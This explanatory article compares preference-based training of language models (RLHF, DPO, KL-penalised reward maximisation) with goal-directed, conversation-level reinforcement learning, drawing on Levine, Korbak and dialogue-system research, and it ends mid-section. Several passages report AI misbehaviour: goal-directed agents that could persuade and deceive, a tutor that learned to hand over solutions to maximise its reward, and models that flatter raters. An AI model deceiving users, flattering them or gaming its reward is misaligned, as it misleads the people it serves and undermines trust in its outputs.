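# Preference satisfaction versus goal-directed action as models of language generation

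## What is the disagreement about?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next from the text so far. When the program interacts with people, researchers can treat it either as producing text that people like or as choosing one utterance after another to achieve a goal. This choice of view affects how developers train language models and what they should expect from them.

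Suppose a customer asks an automated travel agent for a holiday idea. The agent could suggest a week on Crete, a walking tour in the Dolomites and a long weekend in Lisbon, each with an appealing sentence or two. Or it could suggest nothing yet and ask whether the customer would rather be active or lie on a beach. Taken alone, the list looks more helpful, but if the customer hates heat and has two small children, the question is more likely to lead to a trip the family enjoys. In *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) use a travel agent to make the point that language models of the time tended to make a poorly informed guess straight away, when a good agent would first have found out what the customer liked.

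The model writes in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Everything it writes before the customer speaks again is one *reply*. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A rule that assigns probabilities to actions in this way is called a *policy*, and training changes the policy. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes text, a scoring procedure gives the text a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward text more likely.

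The *horizon* is the number of future steps that the training objective takes into account. A single-reply objective scores the list, or the question, as soon as the reply is complete. A conversation-level objective scores the reply only after the exchange ends, based on how it turned out, so somebody has to answer the question about beaches. Developers can use records of real conversations, but often they have another language model, called a *user simulator*, play the customer.

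### Imitation, preference and result

Developers may train a text generator to imitate what people write, to produce what people prefer, or to bring about a result. In practice, imitation comes first. A model trained only on internet text continues a prompt the way internet text would. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this stage, received the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with a jumble of dates, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through preference training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

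In preference training, people compare outputs and say which they like better. A *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then tunes the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training for a result instead scores the language model on an outcome, such as whether a booking is made, a program runs, or a maths answer matches the known solution.

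Lambert describes all three as parts of how companies now turn a raw model into an assistant. Imitating selected examples mostly teaches the format of question and answer. Preference training mostly shapes style. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers improves skills such as mathematics. The parts also overlap. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, finished training its R1 model with a stage that combined checkable problems and preference-based reward models. So nobody has to pick one aim for an entire system. The disagreement is about which aim should govern how the assistant talks to people, the part that interested Sergey Levine, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley.

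### Levine's essay

Levine (2022), in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, contrasted preference satisfaction with goal-directed action. The archive of Levine's newsletter, *Learning and Control*, dates the essay to 4 December 2022, four days after ChatGPT appeared. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* quotes a 30 November post about the chatbot by Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The essay's date matters because Levine's target is that first ChatGPT, and assistants have since had a good deal of other kinds of training.

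Levine begins by arguing that a model trained to imitate text learns to guess what a person on the internet would have written, which differs from getting a task done. Its training doesn't reward correctness itself, so it favours the correct answer to a maths problem only to the extent that people typed wrong answers less often. The model also reflects the tone of its prompt, so programmers could get better code by first claiming to be experts.

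Levine concludes that language models can be useful in purposeful systems, but that people have been using them for the wrong job. A language model models people, or more literally the keys they press on keyboards. A good predictor of human behaviour is very useful to a system that has to deal with humans, provided that something else supplies the purpose. In Levine's proposal, reinforcement learning supplies it. The learning algorithm might plan ahead by using the language model to predict how a listener would respond to each possible utterance. Or it could build on what the language model has learned about people to estimate directly how much reward an utterance will eventually lead to.

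OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train ChatGPT, so Levine has to explain why that was not enough. Levine contrasts seeing language generation as "selecting goal-directed actions in a sequential process" with seeing it as "producing outputs satisfying user preferences". OpenAI had done the latter. Levine points to a symptom of this, which is that ChatGPT gave uncannily good answers but almost never asked the user a clarifying question. In the post that launched the system, OpenAI (2022) acknowledged that the model would ideally ask when a query was ambiguous, but that it usually guessed what the user meant. OpenAI also explained there that, to collect comparisons for the reward model, it took a message the model had written in a conversation, sampled several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. Levine is therefore right that ChatGPT had learned from rankings of single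 messages and that it seldom asked questions, but the essay contains no experiment comparing the two kinds of training to show that the rankings were the cause.

Levine's larger claim is that satisfying preferences does not by itself produce agents that outdo humans at particular tasks, especially interactive ones. An agent that aims directly at an end goal, and has enormous amounts of data about human behaviour, could probably reach some goals more effectively than people do. Part of the reason is that a useful reward may depend on what users do later, in ways that neither the designer nor the user could state as a preference. Recommendation engines already work like this. Their reward comes from clicks and other signs of engagement, without anyone telling them that one film is a better suggestion than another. Levine then imagines a tutor whose reward is the student's mark in an exam taken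 after the lesson.

Learning by trial and error on live students or customers would require too many conversations to repeat for every application. Levine instead proposes *offline* reinforcement learning, which learns to act better from records of past interactions, in this case of people doing the same job. The essay gives the example of a technical support desk. A friendly expert improves an annoyed customer's mood by asking about their day, but then fails to fix the fault. Records of other calls show that customers in a good mood stay patient through long repairs. An algorithm that estimates the eventual reward of each utterance can combine these lessons to help an angry customer with a hard technical problem, even if no expert in the records managed both. Levine's group had recently built a method of this kind, implicit language Q-learning.

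This is the essay's most concrete argument for how a machine could surpass the people it learns from, and Levine qualifies it with "in principle" more than once. Much of what matters in a conversation stays in the speakers' heads, where the algorithm cannot observe it. Some tasks have only a handful of complete recorded dialogues. Levine also warns that agents of this kind could be good at persuasion and deception. Two years later, in *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) acknowledged that offline methods of this kind had proved "particularly challenging to scale" to large language models. The essay seems stronger as an analysis of what each kind of training rewards than as a forecast about Levine's preferred method.

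### Two differences inside one contrast

Levine's contrast varies both the objective's time horizon and the source of the score, and the essay's arguments do not all concern the same one. The model's failure to ask a clarifying question is mainly a matter of horizon. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, point out that a rater can hardly tell whether a direct answer or a request for details is better without seeing how the user reacts and what the model does next. Showing the rater the finished conversation would remove that difficulty, but the score would still be a person's judgement of text.

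The recommendation engine illustrates a different source for the score. A click can follow a single suggestion, so the engine doesn't need to look far ahead. The hope of surpassing humans also depends on the source of the score. Silver and Sutton (2025) give the fullest version of that argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. In what they call human prejudgement, an expert rates an agent's action without seeing its consequences, so the agent cannot discover any strategy that the expert underrates. They want "grounded" rewards instead, which are signals that arise from the environment, such as exam results for an assistant that teaches a language. They treat the length of an agent's experience as a separate matter. Levine's tutor is a vivid example, but it changes both the source of the score and how far ahead the system must look, so it is a poor guide to which change matters.

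Researchers have built systems of all four kinds. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) kept the short horizon but changed the source of the reward. They trained a model at Meta to rewrite advertisers' text, using a reward model trained on pairs of past ads that had the same image and target audience and differed only in wording. The ad with more clicks per view counted as the better one. The training formula is the same as in RLHF, except for an added penalty on length. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, those who received this model had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those who received a model trained only to imitate good ads.

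Shani and colleagues kept preferences as the training signal but applied them over a longer horizon. They trained a teacher model on comparisons between two complete conversations with a simulated student, using a written set of principles to define effective learning.

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) describes the model closest to Levine's tutor. The model discusses a maths problem with a simulated student. The student then tries the problem several times, and the model's reward is the share of correct attempts.

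| | A person's or judge's view of the text supplies the score | A result in the world supplies the score |
|---|---|---|
| The objective looks at one reply | OpenAI had trainers rank alternative versions of one ChatGPT message | Jiang and colleagues scored ad text by the clicks that past ads had drawn |
| The objective looks at the whole conversation | Shani and colleagues compared complete lessons with each other | Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues checked whether a simulated student could solve the problem after the lesson |

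Real systems do not always fit in one cell, because a reward can combine a result with a judgement of text. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues first rewarded their tutor only for the student's success. The tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of test dialogues, which worked because the student could reread the conversation. The researchers then subtracted a penalty whenever language models acting as judges rejected the teaching. At the heaviest penalty they tried in this form, the tutor gave away the solution in 5.4% of dialogues, and the student's gain in solving rate fell from 36.2 to 21.2 percentage points.

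Horizon also varies by degree. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) describes a tutor trained to favour utterances likely to make the student's next answer correct. This horizon extends past the tutor's own reply but falls well short of the end of the lesson. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) reports that early successes came from optimising single replies, and that researchers have since extended the same preference methods to entire conversations. This shift, down the left-hand column of the table, brings the field closer to Levine on horizon but doesn't change the source of the score.

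The source is the harder of the two to pin down, because people are part of the world. Jiang and colleagues describe each click as a small piece of human feedback, so that thousands of people in effect rate every ad. Silver and Sutton count a user's report that a cake tasted good as a grounded reward, even though it is a human opinion, because the user has eaten the cake. An expert who approves the recipe after only reading it has prejudged it. On this view, a reward is grounded if it reflects what happened after somebody acted on the text, even if a human reports the result.

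### Two senses of "model"

A "model of language generation" can be a description of what a finished system does or a choice about how to train one. Saying that a chatbot behaves as if it were trying to please is a description, and it is a good one if it predicts the chatbot's behaviour better than the alternatives. The training choice is whether to score each reply as a finished product or treat it as a move in a longer process. Levine writes of "viewing" language generation in one way or the other, which permits both readings, though the essay's recommendations are about training.

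Evidence for a claim in one sense may not support it in the other. If the travel agent from the beginning asks a sensible question before suggesting anything, that supports describing it as goal-directed. It doesn't show that the model was trained on bookings, because it could have picked up the habit by imitating transcripts of good travel agents, or from raters who liked questions. The first version of the tutor built by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues was rewarded only for the outcome of a whole conversation, yet an observer who watched it hand over the answer would have had trouble telling it from an ordinary assistant satisfying a request. And an experiment in which conversation-level training raises students' scores gives developers a reason to choose that objective for tutoring, but it doesn't establish how best to describe the assistants people already use, most of which are products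 of several kinds of training.

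## How does training on preferences treat a reply?

Preference training treats each reply as a finished piece of text. OpenAI established the standard form of RLHF with InstructGPT and reused its methods for ChatGPT. Lambert reports that InstructGPT's training used roughly 10,000 example answers to imitate, 33,000 prompts for the comparisons that trained the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the final stage of reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that people preferred InstructGPT to much larger models guided only by a prompt.

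### From comparisons to a reward

Each comparison is a person's choice between two replies to the same prompt, which includes any conversation so far. That choice is not yet a number, and reinforcement learning needs a number. Most developers get one from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. If r(A) is the reward of reply A, and exp(r(A)) is its strength, then:

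P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

How often one reply wins a comparison with another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88%.

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the whole text. For each recorded comparison, the formula turns the numbers for the two replies into a probability that the person would choose as they did. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Some developers also ask raters how strongly they prefer one reply, for instance on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers have often reduced the answer to a win or loss before training. The reward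 model can then learn the strength of a preference only from how consistently people choose one kind of reply over another.

### Maximising reward at a price

In the final stage, the language model writes replies to new prompts and the reward model scores them. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the original model. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty measures how far apart they are. To compute it, we divide the probability of each reply π writes by that reply's probability under π₀, take the logarithm, and average over replies. It is zero if the model hasn't changed. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes moving away from the original.

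*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to what it was trained on, so a language model that moves too far from such text may get high scores for bad replies. Without the penalty, the language model's replies would also narrow to a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. For a conversation so far x and a possible reply y, the best policy is

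π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy, π\*, multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(reward/β), then divides by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. It is the best because, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out by rewriting the objective, any policy π falls short of the highest achievable value by exactly β × KL(π, π\*). This shortfall is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π\* are the same.

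Suppose the travel agent from the opening example has just three possible replies to a request for a holiday idea, with these invented probabilities and rewards:

| Reply | Original probability | Reward | Tuned probability, β = 1 | Tuned probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Three suggestions | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Three suggestions with reasons | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

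With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the original probabilities by these gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their total, 2.15, gives the fourth column. The reply with reasons has the highest reward but is still not the most likely, because its original probability was so low. Halving β squares the multipliers, which raises that reply's probability to about two thirds.

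The penalty gives a mixture of replies a higher total than always giving the top reply. With β = 1, a model that always gave three suggestions with reasons would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.303, for a total of −0.303. The original model gets a reward of 0.5 and no penalty. The mixture in the table gets a reward of 1.064 and a penalty of 0.297, for a total of 0.767, which is the highest possible.

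Since the formula multiplies the original probabilities, a good reply that the original model almost never gave may remain rare. *SAGE* (2026) identifies this as a drawback when developers train models on problems with checkable answers, because correct but unusual solutions get neglected. That case also shows that the formula applies whether the reward comes from a reward model trained on preferences, a count of clicks or a program that checks an answer.

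### Direct preference optimisation

The exact solution is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every reply the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid computing it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log(π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards for two replies to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both replies, so it cancels. The formula for predicting people's choices then contains only the best policy and the original model.

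In the example, with β = 1, tuning multiplies the probability of three suggestions with reasons by 3.43 and the probability of one suggestion by 0.464. The ratio of these factors is 7.39, and its natural logarithm is 2, the difference between the two rewards. Anyone who knew only the probabilities before and after tuning could therefore work out which replies people preferred, and by how much.

DPO therefore trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with the loss that developers would otherwise use for a reward model. Each step makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected reply less likely, relative to the original model. The step is larger when the model ranks the rejected reply above the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to produce degenerate text.

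DPO needs no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to write new text during training. In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising, and replying in single-turn dialogue. But DPO reaches the same optimum as RLHF only in theory. In practice it learns from a fixed collection of replies, while RLHF keeps sampling new ones from the model as it changes. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning has continued to win out despite being more complex.

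### A decision with no next step

RLHF and DPO both solve a *contextual bandit* problem. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler picks a machine, pulls the lever and gets a payout, and the pull doesn't affect what the machines do next. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also sees some information before choosing. For a language model, the information is the conversation so far, the choice is an entire reply, and the payout is the reward.

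In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation in which the learner acts next. Lambert points out that this doesn't happen in standard RLHF, because developers draw prompts from a dataset and the model's reply to one prompt doesn't determine the next. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, traces the same setup to earlier work on machine translation, in which a system produced a whole sentence as a single action and learned from a user's rating. Cai also shows how to write a DPO update as an ordinary reinforcement learning update, with a reward of +1 for the chosen reply, −1 for the rejected one, and extra weight for pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

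Training on long conversations doesn't necessarily change this. A common practice, according to Lambert, is to split a conversation into several training prompts, one for each turn. If the travel agent asks whether the customer likes beaches, and the customer says that the children can't stand the heat, that answer becomes part of the context for the next comparison. The agent's next suggestion may be excellent as a result. But the training gives the question no credit for it, because the comparison that included the question ended before the customer answered.

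Raters compare replies to the same prompt, so their choices also can't establish whether the rewards for one prompt are higher than the rewards for another. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward for every reply to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. This is harmless when the objective covers only one reply. A conversation-level objective also has to distinguish a conversation that is going well from one that is going badly, and the comparisons alone don't provide that information. Raters may still think about later turns when they choose, even though the training objective covers only a single reply.

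### Is reinforcement learning the right framework?

Some researchers consider the single-reply view the correct way to understand language models, not a simplification. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for tuning these models.

Korbak and colleagues first consider training without the KL penalty. The surest way for a language model to maximise its average reward would then be to write the single highest-scoring text every time. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, yet nobody would want a model that could write only one thing. A better search for good texts would only find that one text sooner. They cite earlier experiments in translation, summarisation, storytelling, dialogue and programming in which maximising a reward made text less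 fluent or less varied.

Korbak and colleagues think the full range of probabilities is valuable, though they accept that there is a case for saying that somebody who asks for a summary needs only the best one. Developers can use the range to measure how uncertain the model is. The single most likely output is also often poor, and methods that draw on many possible answers can improve on it considerably.

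With the KL penalty, the best policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a belief on evidence. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. Then exp(reward) is that probability, and the best policy's probabilities are those of the original model, given that the text is inoffensive. The original model is the prior belief, the reward supplies the evidence, and training approximates the updated belief.

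On this account, developers define the range of text they want and, as a separate job, find a way to produce it. If they want a chatbot that never swears, they can define the target as everything the original model would write except texts that contain swear words. They can then train a model to match that target, or they can leave the original model unchanged, discard any reply that contains a swear word and sample again. If the chatbot misbehaves, they can ask whether they chose the wrong target or approximated the right one poorly.

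#### The double dissociation

Korbak and colleagues then offer what they call a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for evidence that each of two functions can work without the other. Reinforcement learning without the KL penalty leads to degenerate text, while matching a target distribution works well without reinforcement learning. Their example of the latter is Generative Distributional Control, which also fits the model to a target but averages the mismatch over the target's texts instead of the model's own. Its results are comparable to those of penalised reinforcement learning, yet it cannot be rewritten as reward maximisation. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises a reward.

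The argument gives good reason to think that developers want more from a text generator than the highest average reward, but it is less decisive about what reinforcement learning does in practice. Collapse onto one text is the end point of perfect optimisation, and real training stops well short of that. Lambert reviews later experiments in which models trained with reinforcement learning stayed close to the original model even without an explicit KL penalty, apparently because the model learns from text that it already tends to write. However, those experiments measured how well models kept their other skills, not how varied their writing was.

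*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, as Korbak and colleagues do, but proposes a different remedy. It argues that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. Dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome instead removes that pressure without any KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum never reduces a possible output's probability to zero, but the probability can still be very small. In the travel example with β = 0.1, every reply remains possible, yet the reply that gives three suggestions with reasons has more than 99.9% of the probability.

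Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge gaps in their theory. It doesn't explain why reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence in experiments at the AI company Anthropic, and it gives developers little help in choosing settings.

#### Does a language model have a state?

The case against reinforcement learning depends on a premise that Korbak and colleagues state in passing: "we don't have a notion of state for LMs". In reinforcement learning, the state is the situation in which the learner acts. They describe a language model mathematically as a set of probabilities over complete texts. The premise is reasonable for isolated texts, because nothing happens after the text ends and the only choice is which text to write.

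A prompt gives the model a context, but it doesn't add a next step. Strictly speaking, a reply also contains states, since every token changes the text that the next token must continue. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that these changes are completely predictable, because the next state is just the text so far plus one token. Choosing tokens one by one, with a single reward at the end, is therefore equivalent to choosing a whole reply.

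The premise fails when a user answers, because what the user says next depends on the agent's reply and on facts the agent doesn't know. This weakens the argument about collapse, since an agent that always made the same choice in the same situation would still have different conversations with different users. The problem wouldn't disappear entirely, because everyone who opened with an identical request for a poem would still get the same poem.

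The Bayesian formula also needs more care in a conversation. If a developer treated the whole exchange as one text and multiplied its probability by exp(reward/β), helpful lines from the agent would become more likely, but so would convenient lines from the customer, such as an unprompted remark about the children and the heat. The agent can choose only its own replies, based on what customers are likely to say in response, so it faces a sequential decision problem.

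The Bayesian approach can handle such problems. Korbak and colleagues derive their account from a framework called control as inference, citing a 2018 tutorial by Levine. So their paper gives a good reason to prefer one mathematical description of tuning over another, but no reason to limit the horizon to one reply.

### Why developers use comparisons

The practical case for preference training doesn't depend on that dispute. Many requests have no measurable outcome. If somebody asks for help with a letter of condolence, the developer will never find out how the bereaved family felt when they read it, which is the result that matters. But a person who sees two drafts can usually say which is better. Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, and Lambert considers this one of the main reasons preference data works. The chosen reply can be incorrect, provided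 it is better than the alternative.

Comparisons are also fairly cheap. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a comparison by a leading AI model costs less than a cent. A comparison requires only a prompt and two replies, whereas training on the result of a conversation often requires a user simulator as well. If the simulator behaves unlike real people, the model could learn habits that fail with them. Single-reply comparisons avoid this risk because they don't require predicting what the user would do next.

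The judgements are less reliable than a single reward number makes them look. Korbak and colleagues report that raters agreed with each other 68% of the time in an early project on summaries and 72% of the time for InstructGPT. Some of this disagreement is error, but some reflects real differences in what people want, and a single reward averages over both. Raters may also favour replies that flatter them. AI judges are more consistent, but Lambert warns that they have systematic biases, which training can pass on to the model. Comparing whole conversations would not by itself solve these problems, because they come from the judges, human or AI.

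### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Developers still train on preferences between single replies, but this is now one part of a larger process. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among recent models that use DPO. NVIDIA trained Nemotron Nano 3 by reinforcement learning on a mixture of human preferences and feedback from language models. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model that learns from a larger one, trains with DPO for one pass over a set of comparisons, and then has further rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model for agents that run on a user's own device, trained with RLHF, automatic checks and signals of task success in the same stage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that companies usually keep updating the comparisons and the reward model rather than running RLHF just once.

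One newer way to judge open-ended text is with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a particular prompt. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The criteria include whether the reply lists exactly five and whether each comes from a different culture and period. A language model marks the reply against the rubric, and the mark becomes the reward. This is more specific than asking which of two replies is better, but it still scores one reply by its text.

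The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agents when they can check results automatically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that a program that checks the answer replaces the reward model, while the reinforcement learning step stays the same. For a maths problem, this changes the source of the score but not the horizon, since the model still gives one answer and receives one reward.

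Training for agents can change both. *LoongSage* (2026) explains that an agent's reward depends on whether it completed a task, not on whether one response was correct. The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning has moved from preferences towards checkable results and feedback from an environment, although developers still combine all of these with examples to imitate.

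This looks like a move towards Levine's position, but mostly in a different kind of task. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers trained two experts separately, one for agentic work and one for alignment, and then had a single model learn from both. They trained the agentic expert on long tasks in areas such as mathematics, programming, web search and professional knowledge work. In most of these, the next step depends on a file, a program or a web page rather than on what a person says. Lambert notes that the leading companies have not published full details of their methods, so it is hard to know how much they train their assistants on the results of conversations with people.

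## How does treating conversation as a sequence of actions work?

The idea that speaking is a form of action comes from philosophy and is much older than language models. The philosopher J. L. Austin drew attention to sentences that do something instead of describing something. Anyone who says "I hereby suggest you leave" makes a suggestion by saying it. The sentence is neither true nor false, but it can go wrong as other actions can, for instance if the speaker is insincere.

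Austin later argued that anyone who utters a sentence performs three acts at once. The *locutionary* act is uttering words that have a meaning. The *illocutionary* act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as requesting, warning or apologising. The *perlocutionary* act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as convincing or frightening somebody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012), these distinctions are now more or less canonical.

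A rater who reads a warning can tell whether it is clear and polite, but finding out whether it frightened anyone requires observing the listener or simulating one. Raters who compare replies mostly judge what Austin called the illocutionary act, in this case the warning itself, while a reward for results measures the perlocutionary effect, in this case the listener's fear.

### Requests as steps in a plan

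*Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (Cohen and Perrault, 1979) put Austin's idea in a form that a computer could use. In the planning programs of the time, an action had preconditions, which had to be true before anyone could perform it, and effects, which were true afterwards. To reach a goal, a program searched for a chain of actions in which earlier actions made the preconditions of later ones true. The paper defined requests and statements in the same way, except that their effects are changes in what people believe.

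In one of their examples, the program's goal is for John to be outside the room. Working backwards, it finds that John can achieve this by walking out. To walk out, John must be in the room, which he already is, and he must want to leave, which the program has no evidence that he does. John will want to leave if he believes he can and knows that the program's goal is for him to leave. A request informs him of that goal. The finished plan is therefore a request followed by John walking out, and the program treats both as the same kind of action.

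The request changes only what John believes the program wants. Making him want to leave is a separate step, so he can understand the request and still refuse. Cohen and Perrault admit that their account of this step is trivial, since it assumes that people want to do whatever they know somebody wants them to do, if they think they can.

In this approach, a question is a request to be told something. If the program needs Mary's location before it can continue, it adds finding out to its goals. If it also believes that Joe knows, it can plan to have Joe tell it, and the first step of that plan is to ask him. The program asks because a later step depends on the answer, so it doesn't need a separate rule that questions are good.

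Cohen had written a program that could construct most of these plans, but the theory didn't cover how to put a request into words. It applied only to conversations with a fixed topic in which people cooperate on a task, and it assumed that everyone draws every logical consequence of what they believe. It also had no probabilities, so a planner couldn't estimate how likely John was to refuse and had no way to choose between a blunt request and a tactful one.

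### Learning what to say on the telephone

People who built telephone systems had to work with probabilities because speech recognition was unreliable and callers were unpredictable. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000), in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, treated the design of a dialogue system as an optimisation problem. They described a conversation as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a decision problem where each action changes the state in which the next choice is made. They first estimated from recorded dialogues how users behave, then ran reinforcement learning against a simulated user built from those estimates. In an air travel information task, this method produced behaviour similar to strategies that several research groups had designed by hand.

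Their reason for using a simulated user still applies. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) explain in *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* that a system could in theory learn from human users or from recordings, but the number of possible dialogues is vast.

In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011; first published 2002) did without a simulator by keeping the problem very small. Their system, NJFun, asked callers for an activity, a place and a time of day, then told them about things to do in New Jersey. The designers fixed the obvious decisions in advance and had the system learn two other kinds. It learned whether to ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a narrow one, such as a request for the name of a town, and whether to ask the caller to confirm an answer or move on.

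Singh and colleagues summarised each state with seven features, including the speech recogniser's confidence and how often the system had already asked, because they considered the obvious choice, the whole transcript, impractical. These features gave 62 states. The system had two options in 42 of them, which still allows 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, different policies.

During training, NJFun chose at random between the options while 54 AT&T employees used it for 311 calls. Each call received a reward of +1 if the system searched its database for exactly the right activity, place and time, and −1 otherwise, with no other rewards during the call. Singh and colleagues then counted how often each action in each state had led to each next state, and used the proportions as probabilities.

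#### The Bellman equation

With those probabilities, it is possible to work out what an action in the middle of a call is worth, even though the reward comes only at the end. The *Q-value* of an action is the total future reward expected after taking it. The best possible Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

In words, the value of action a in state s is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Singh and colleagues set it to 1, so later rewards count in full.

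Suppose NJFun has heard "Lambertville", and in this state it has the town right 70% of the time and everything else correct. The numbers in this example are invented. If the system moves on, its expected reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. If it checks, 70% of the time the caller says yes and success is certain, which is worth 1. The other 30% of the time, the caller says no and the system asks for the town again. If it gets the new answer right 80% of the time, asking again is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Checking is therefore worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, although the check itself earns no reward.

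An algorithm can start from arbitrary Q-values and repeatedly replace each one with the right-hand side of the equation. Each replacement is a *Bellman backup*, and with repetition the Q-values of the opening words come to reflect how the conversation ends. The best policy then takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state. If the interaction always ended after one reply, the second term would be zero and the Q-value would equal the reward. This is the contextual bandit setting of preference training, so a single-reply objective is a special case of the equation.

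#### What NJFun achieved

The learned policy began with an open question, became more directive when it had to ask again, and mostly checked answers that had been recognised with low confidence. In 124 test calls by 21 other people, it completed 64% of tasks, compared with 52% for the random choices made in training (p = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). The improvement came once callers had some practice. Completion rose from 46% to 69% in the last four of each caller's six tasks, but fell from 66% to 55% in the first two, a drop that could be due to chance.

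Random choice is also a weak baseline. Singh and colleagues compared their learned policy with five standard policies, using the training calls that happened to follow each one. The learned policy scored highest, but each estimate relied on 5 to 15 calls, and its lead over the best standard policy was not significant.

None of the five measures of callers' opinions changed significantly with the improved system, and the average answer to whether a call had been good, so-so or bad fell from 0.18 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. The training reward had counted only completed tasks. Singh and colleagues could have used the callers' ratings as the reward instead, with the same states, actions and equation, because using an MDP lets a system account for later turns but doesn't determine where the reward comes from.

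### The transcript as the state

Language models made it practical to use the whole transcript as the state, because they take a transcript as input. In Hong and colleagues' version, the state is every token so far and an action is one more token. When the agent writes the special token that ends its turn, the user's reply joins the transcript. The agent can't predict that reply with certainty, so mathematically the user is a random environment. The reward depends on the finished conversation.

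The transcript may not contain all the information needed to choose the best reply. A customer who hates heat and one who loves it can open with identical words, yet the best reply to each is different. Hong and colleagues therefore use a *hidden-parameter MDP*, in which a hidden variable z represents things like the user's interests and budget, and affects both the user's answers and the conversation's reward. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, similarly describe dialogue as a *partially observable* MDP, in which the true state includes the speaker's state of mind but the agent sees only the words.

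An agent can handle this by keeping an explicit probability for each type of customer and updating it after every answer. Hong and colleagues instead rely on the language model, which can use clues in the transcript without representing z separately. The designer then doesn't have to list the relevant facts about customers in advance, but it is hard to check what the agent has inferred about the person it is talking to.

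#### Tokens or replies

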